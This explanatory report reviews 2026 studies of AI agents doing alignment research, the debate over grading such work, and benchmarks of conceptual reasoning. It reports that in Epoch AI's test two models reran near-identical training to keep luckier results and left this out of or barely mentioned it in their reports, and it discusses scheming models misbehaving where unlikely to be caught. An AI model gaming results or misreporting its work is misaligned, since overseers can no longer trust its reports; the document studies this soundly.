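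For each failure, the researchers kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods reduced misbehaviour in almost all of the tests with Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents situations to provoke another. But when agents worked on only a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Several different training proxies may therefore teach something that one alone would not.

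With these methods, scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of them. The check on general ability did not reject the methods because it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. No single drop was conclusive, but the fall in every case suggests that some of the damage was real.

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, however, and each of the agents' winning methods was the best of about 150. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

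A second experiment gives better evidence on the value of human guidance. Thirty runs started from a researcher's idea, and in 30 others the agents chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. In the earlier weak-to-strong study, different starting directions helped a lot, but mainly by keeping the agents from all trying the same thing. Without different starting directions, the agents still reached almost three times the human baseline.

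The agents still relied heavily on human research. Every run began with a survey of the published literature, which four other agents had prepared. For flattery, 98% of their methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from one run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although a difference between two single runs could be chance. The ten failures are also among the most studied in alignment. One more expert's idea may add little when a model can already draw on a large literature, but it could add more in a specialty with a few hundred papers.

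In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best dataset, with about 2,400 examples, raised the early version's score on the Petri audit to 65%. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The early version had already received some training on good conduct, and Sonnet 5 selected its data using the same audit that produced the final score. Nobody has tested whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

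The main limit is that the agents need a benchmark for a failure before they can work on mitigating it. The title of another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), reflects this limit. People still have to decide which new failures to look for and whether a benchmark captures them.

### Inventing a method that the model has not read about

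AI agents do not always succeed at research even when they have a score to raise. In Epoch AI's test, described earlier, they had a metric but had to match SDPO, a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Of the two models that had not seen the SDPO paper, only GPT-5.6 Sol made any progress, achieving 15% of SDPO's gain. Owen and Bye think even this came from copying older methods.

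The agents in Anthropic's studies had an easier target. They competed with a week of tuning by two people, or with ideas that nobody had been able to refine, and each experiment was short. Epoch AI's agents started from a strong existing method and had to match SDPO, one of the better ideas in recent research. Their failure is compatible with Anthropic's results, because agents may be very good at searching for improvements to a method and still rarely find an idea as good as SDPO.

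Both models also made their results look better than they were by rerunning nearly identical training and keeping the luckier results. Fable 5 wrote in its reasoning that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves, so such an agent saves less expert time.

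This test helps show whether developers need human research in their training data. If general training could replace that research, a model that had never seen the SDPO paper should have been able to invent something about as good. Sol and Fable 5 could not, while newer models that had probably trained on the paper did better.

But besides being trained on this paper, the newer models are more capable in general and were trained on other recent research. The paper also contained the answer to this test, so training on it could raise a model's score without making the model a better researcher. A model that found SDPO through a search would have much the same advantage.

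Owen and Bye avoided part of this problem by giving Fable 5 the paper's text, which adds information without changing the model's general ability. Fable 5 still did not match the original result. Fable 5.1, a newer model that seemed to remember the paper, tried to build SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. So these models had trouble making the idea work even when they had access to it. Doing so takes practical skill, and models may not learn much of that from published papers.

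A better experiment would train two copies of one model, one with a decade of the field's papers and one without, and test both on questions whose answers neither has seen. Any difference in their scores would show what the model learned from the papers about doing research, beyond the results they report. This would be expensive, and nobody appears to have published such an experiment for AI research.

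### Research without a score

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had no metric to improve, and the human authors rejected both papers the agents wrote. One research question was how well developers can control a language model's personality. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike its training data.

The agents did the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing environment. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the human authors' early ideas, so a poor starting point does not explain their failure.

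They made poor decisions about what to do with those ideas. The agent studying personalities planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents stopped with more than half their budget for model use unspent, although they knew their own AI reviewers still rated the work below the standard for acceptance.

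When reviewers found a serious flaw, the agents usually narrowed their claims and added caveats, which made the papers more honest but no more useful. They did not collect better data or change their approach.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and nearly all of the same failures appeared, so a fault in the first agent's software is a less likely explanation. Still, the study covers only two questions, and the newest models might do better. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two members of the study's core team, acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that they are known for a particular position in the debate about AI improving itself, which could have influenced how they conducted the research.

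The agents behaved better here than those in Epoch AI's test. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no significant attempt to misrepresent results. The agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. They may have behaved better because they had no number to inflate, though the two tests also used different models and instructions.

The agents were weakest at deciding when to abandon an approach, a decision that published papers rarely show. This fits the argument for recording researchers at work, but it also fits the simpler explanation that training on short tasks with quick scores gives a model little practice at deciding when to persist. Kirgis and colleagues did not train any models, so their study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

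The weakness matters more when more of a project needs this kind of judgement. If AI makes half of the work a hundred times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project takes about half the time. A fivefold speed-up requires AI to take over at least 80% of the work, and a tenfold one at least 90%. Greenblatt's guess that models without interesting ideas could speed up safety work five- to tenfold therefore assumes that they can do most of the work. Gillen doubts this because people often have to know the details of an experiment to learn anything from it, so delegating it saves less time than it seems to.

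### Garbage in, garbage out

Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, two alignment researchers, have a more basic objection to automating this work. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, Clymer summarises it as "garbage in, garbage out". They argue that developers want AI to make powerful AI safe because they don't know how to do it themselves, so a model trained on the developers' examples and judgements will learn their mistakes.

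Grading research is easier than doing it, but perhaps not by enough. In 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, debated how suddenly AI would transform the world. Both made reasonable points, and many informed readers could not tell who was right. People who raise this objection expect research done by AI to be similar, with plausible arguments that developers have no way to judge. One commenter on Clymer's essay explains that critics who call such work "slop" mean that its faults are subtle enough to make it hard to distinguish from good work, not just that it is bad.

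Clymer replies that graders don't need to know the right answer, only to recognise good ways of improving beliefs. A grader who doesn't know how student loans affect university enrolment can still notice that a model ignored the best available data, or that it changed its mind for a good reason. Clymer compares graders to the sweepers in curling, who guide a moving stone towards the target without placing it there. A model that keeps improving its beliefs can start with poor ones and end up with better ones than its graders have.

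As a fallback, Clymer suggests training models to imitate how the most reasonable people across a range of political views look for the truth, then letting the models research and debate for a long time. If the imitation were faithful, relying on the models would be at least as good as relying on those people. This version needs a lot of human data showing people reasoning well, but it doesn't need data on which conclusions are correct.

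The weak-to-strong experiments count against the broadest form of the objection, because students often outperformed the supervisors whose flawed labels they learned from. The agents' PGR of 0.97 is an extreme case. But correct labels guided the search for that method, and the supervisor was a small model whose mistakes a larger one could detect. Neither would be true if everyone in a field shared a mistaken belief.

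The study by Kirgis and colleagues suggests a practical difficulty for Clymer's reply. A grader who rewards models for responding to evidence might approve of the agents in that study, because they took criticism seriously, withdrew claims they could not support and stated their uncertainty. Only a grader who knew the subject well would see that they should have collected different data. Clymer expects a model that really tries to improve its work to find such problems, but the agents' own reviewers had found many of them and the papers still did not improve enough.

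### Whether training on long tasks will generalise

Part of this dispute is about how much data a model needs to learn long tasks. Greenblatt thinks future models will probably generalise well from a small amount of reinforcement learning on long tasks, while Gillen thinks they probably won't.

The number of graded projects a model needs could determine whether a laboratory can train it on real research. If a field has 100 specialists and each project takes one of them a day to grade, grading 100 projects would take one day of each specialist's time. Grading 10,000 would take 100 days each, and the field may not have that many worthwhile projects.

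Long tasks are hard to train on unless the model gets frequent feedback along the way, and Gillen thinks AI progress over the past decade has depended on such feedback. A research project may produce no clear signal until the end, and one final score doesn't show which of the project's many decisions was wrong.

Greenblatt claims that developers could get good average performance, by their own measures, if they keep training the model while they use it. Greenblatt does not expect models to become faithful copies of human researchers, and accepts that a scheming model could behave very badly on a few occasions. Gillen answers that the developers' measures won't be good enough for research that matters, and that a good average means little if the model can make serious mistakes wherever it is unlikely to be caught.

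The 2026 studies fit Gillen's description of the present. Agents did best where they got a score after every short experiment and worst where they had to work for days without one. But none of these studies trained a model on long projects and measured how far the improvement spread, so they can't show how much of this training data models would need. Better general training might reduce that amount, as larger models needed fewer labels in the elicitation experiments.

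### Philosophy and other conceptual work

Conceptual research of any length has no experiments that could provide a score. Researchers can still ask experts to judge individual arguments, and experts agree more about these than about conclusions. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) collected short texts that defend a position and objections to those texts, then rated each objection for qualities such as strength, clarity and how central it is to the position.

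One text contains an argument from supposedly purely factual premises to a moral conclusion: Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what somebody believes. Three experts gave this objection 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1 for strength, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. All three experts gave full marks to a better objection, which is that the second premise is partly moral because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

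In these early experiments from 2025, more capable models were generally better at rating the objections, which suggests that conceptual judgement improves with general ability. But letting a model reason at length before answering did not usually help. It should have helped if reinforcement learning on mathematics and code had taught models a way of thinking that carried over to philosophy.

In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combine a larger version of this dataset, called LMCA, with two other tests. One checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent, for example that it never rates two things together as more likely than one of them alone. The other asks decision theory questions that have definite answers. As of August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, and scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024.

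The highest score a model could reasonably get on the index is about 91. Epoch AI explains that an LMCA score is the correlation between a model's ratings and the experts' ratings, multiplied by 100. Because experts don't fully agree, even an ideal model would score about 85 on LMCA. LMCA counts for 60% of the index and the other two tests for 20% each, so the ceiling is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. Models are already close to the limit on decision theory, where Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the questions right. As in the rest of AI research, models do best on questions with definite answers.

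These results are encouraging for transfer, because scores rose steadily as models improved generally and LMCA is not public. But they don't prove it, since developers may have trained on similar material. LMCA also measures agreement with a few people. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all of the arguments, so a model could score well by making the same mistake as her and her colleagues. Rating an argument is also easier than producing a new one.

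*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) tested something closer to doing philosophy. One copy of a model looked for counterexamples to a definition and another repaired the definition, over many rounds, for 20 concepts. A model judge accepted about twice as many of the counterexamples as human experts did. With more rounds, the definitions became longer but no more accurate, much as the agents' papers had gathered caveats without improving. Training with such a judge as the grader would reward many objections that experts reject.

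Low scores can also understate what a model can do. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) asked twelve leading models to apply a moral principle to a situation and set out the steps (*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*). The scores were low, but follow-up experiments suggested that the output format and the task's framing caused much of the problem.

Some optimism about AI philosophy rests on more general arguments. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* argues that AI could work through philosophy quickly because it needs no laboratory, and that a machine could presumably imitate whatever lets people learn philosophical truths. Speed is less useful, though, if nobody can tell whether the work is going in the right direction.

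In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith distinguishes the ability to do good philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects advanced models to acquire the ability eventually, though perhaps too late to help with early safety work. He worries more about the disposition, because a very capable model could predict exactly how people would want to extend an idea such as honesty to a new case and still extend it differently.

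His main example is manipulation. People agree that brainwashing is wrong but disagree about when emotional rhetoric goes too far. A model that can predict how someone will react to every possible wording will face choices that no human adviser has faced. It can't always ask what the person would want, because how it words the question may determine the answer.

Carlsmith thinks philosophy may be harder to evaluate than other conceptual work. Forecasters can test their methods on short-term predictions before the outcomes of long-term ones are known, but no observation ever settles an ethical question. There may not even be a single correct way to extend a moral idea to new cases. If there isn't, training on mathematics and science can't be relied on to teach a model to extend moral ideas the way people would want, because what people want depends partly on their own habits of thought. The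 model would have to learn those habits from people.

He therefore recommends using both kinds of data. Developers should collect excellent examples of people reasoning through live problems, which he prefers to the finished arguments in academic papers. They should also train on related skills, such as logic, legal analysis, well-calibrated forecasting and sensitivity to language. Training on these skills could improve the ability, while the human examples would show the model how people want it to be used.

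Others question whether developers should make a special effort to improve conceptual reasoning. Supporters argue that it would help safety research more than it would help models scheme. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) expects it to help scheming more, arguing that current models are already somewhat misaligned and that their weak conceptual reasoning is much of what stops them from turning scattered bad tendencies into a coherent plan. On this view, developers could get more useful work from models that are strong at narrow tasks and weak at philosophy. People would then have to do the conceptual part of alignment research for longer, and that part has the fewest experts.
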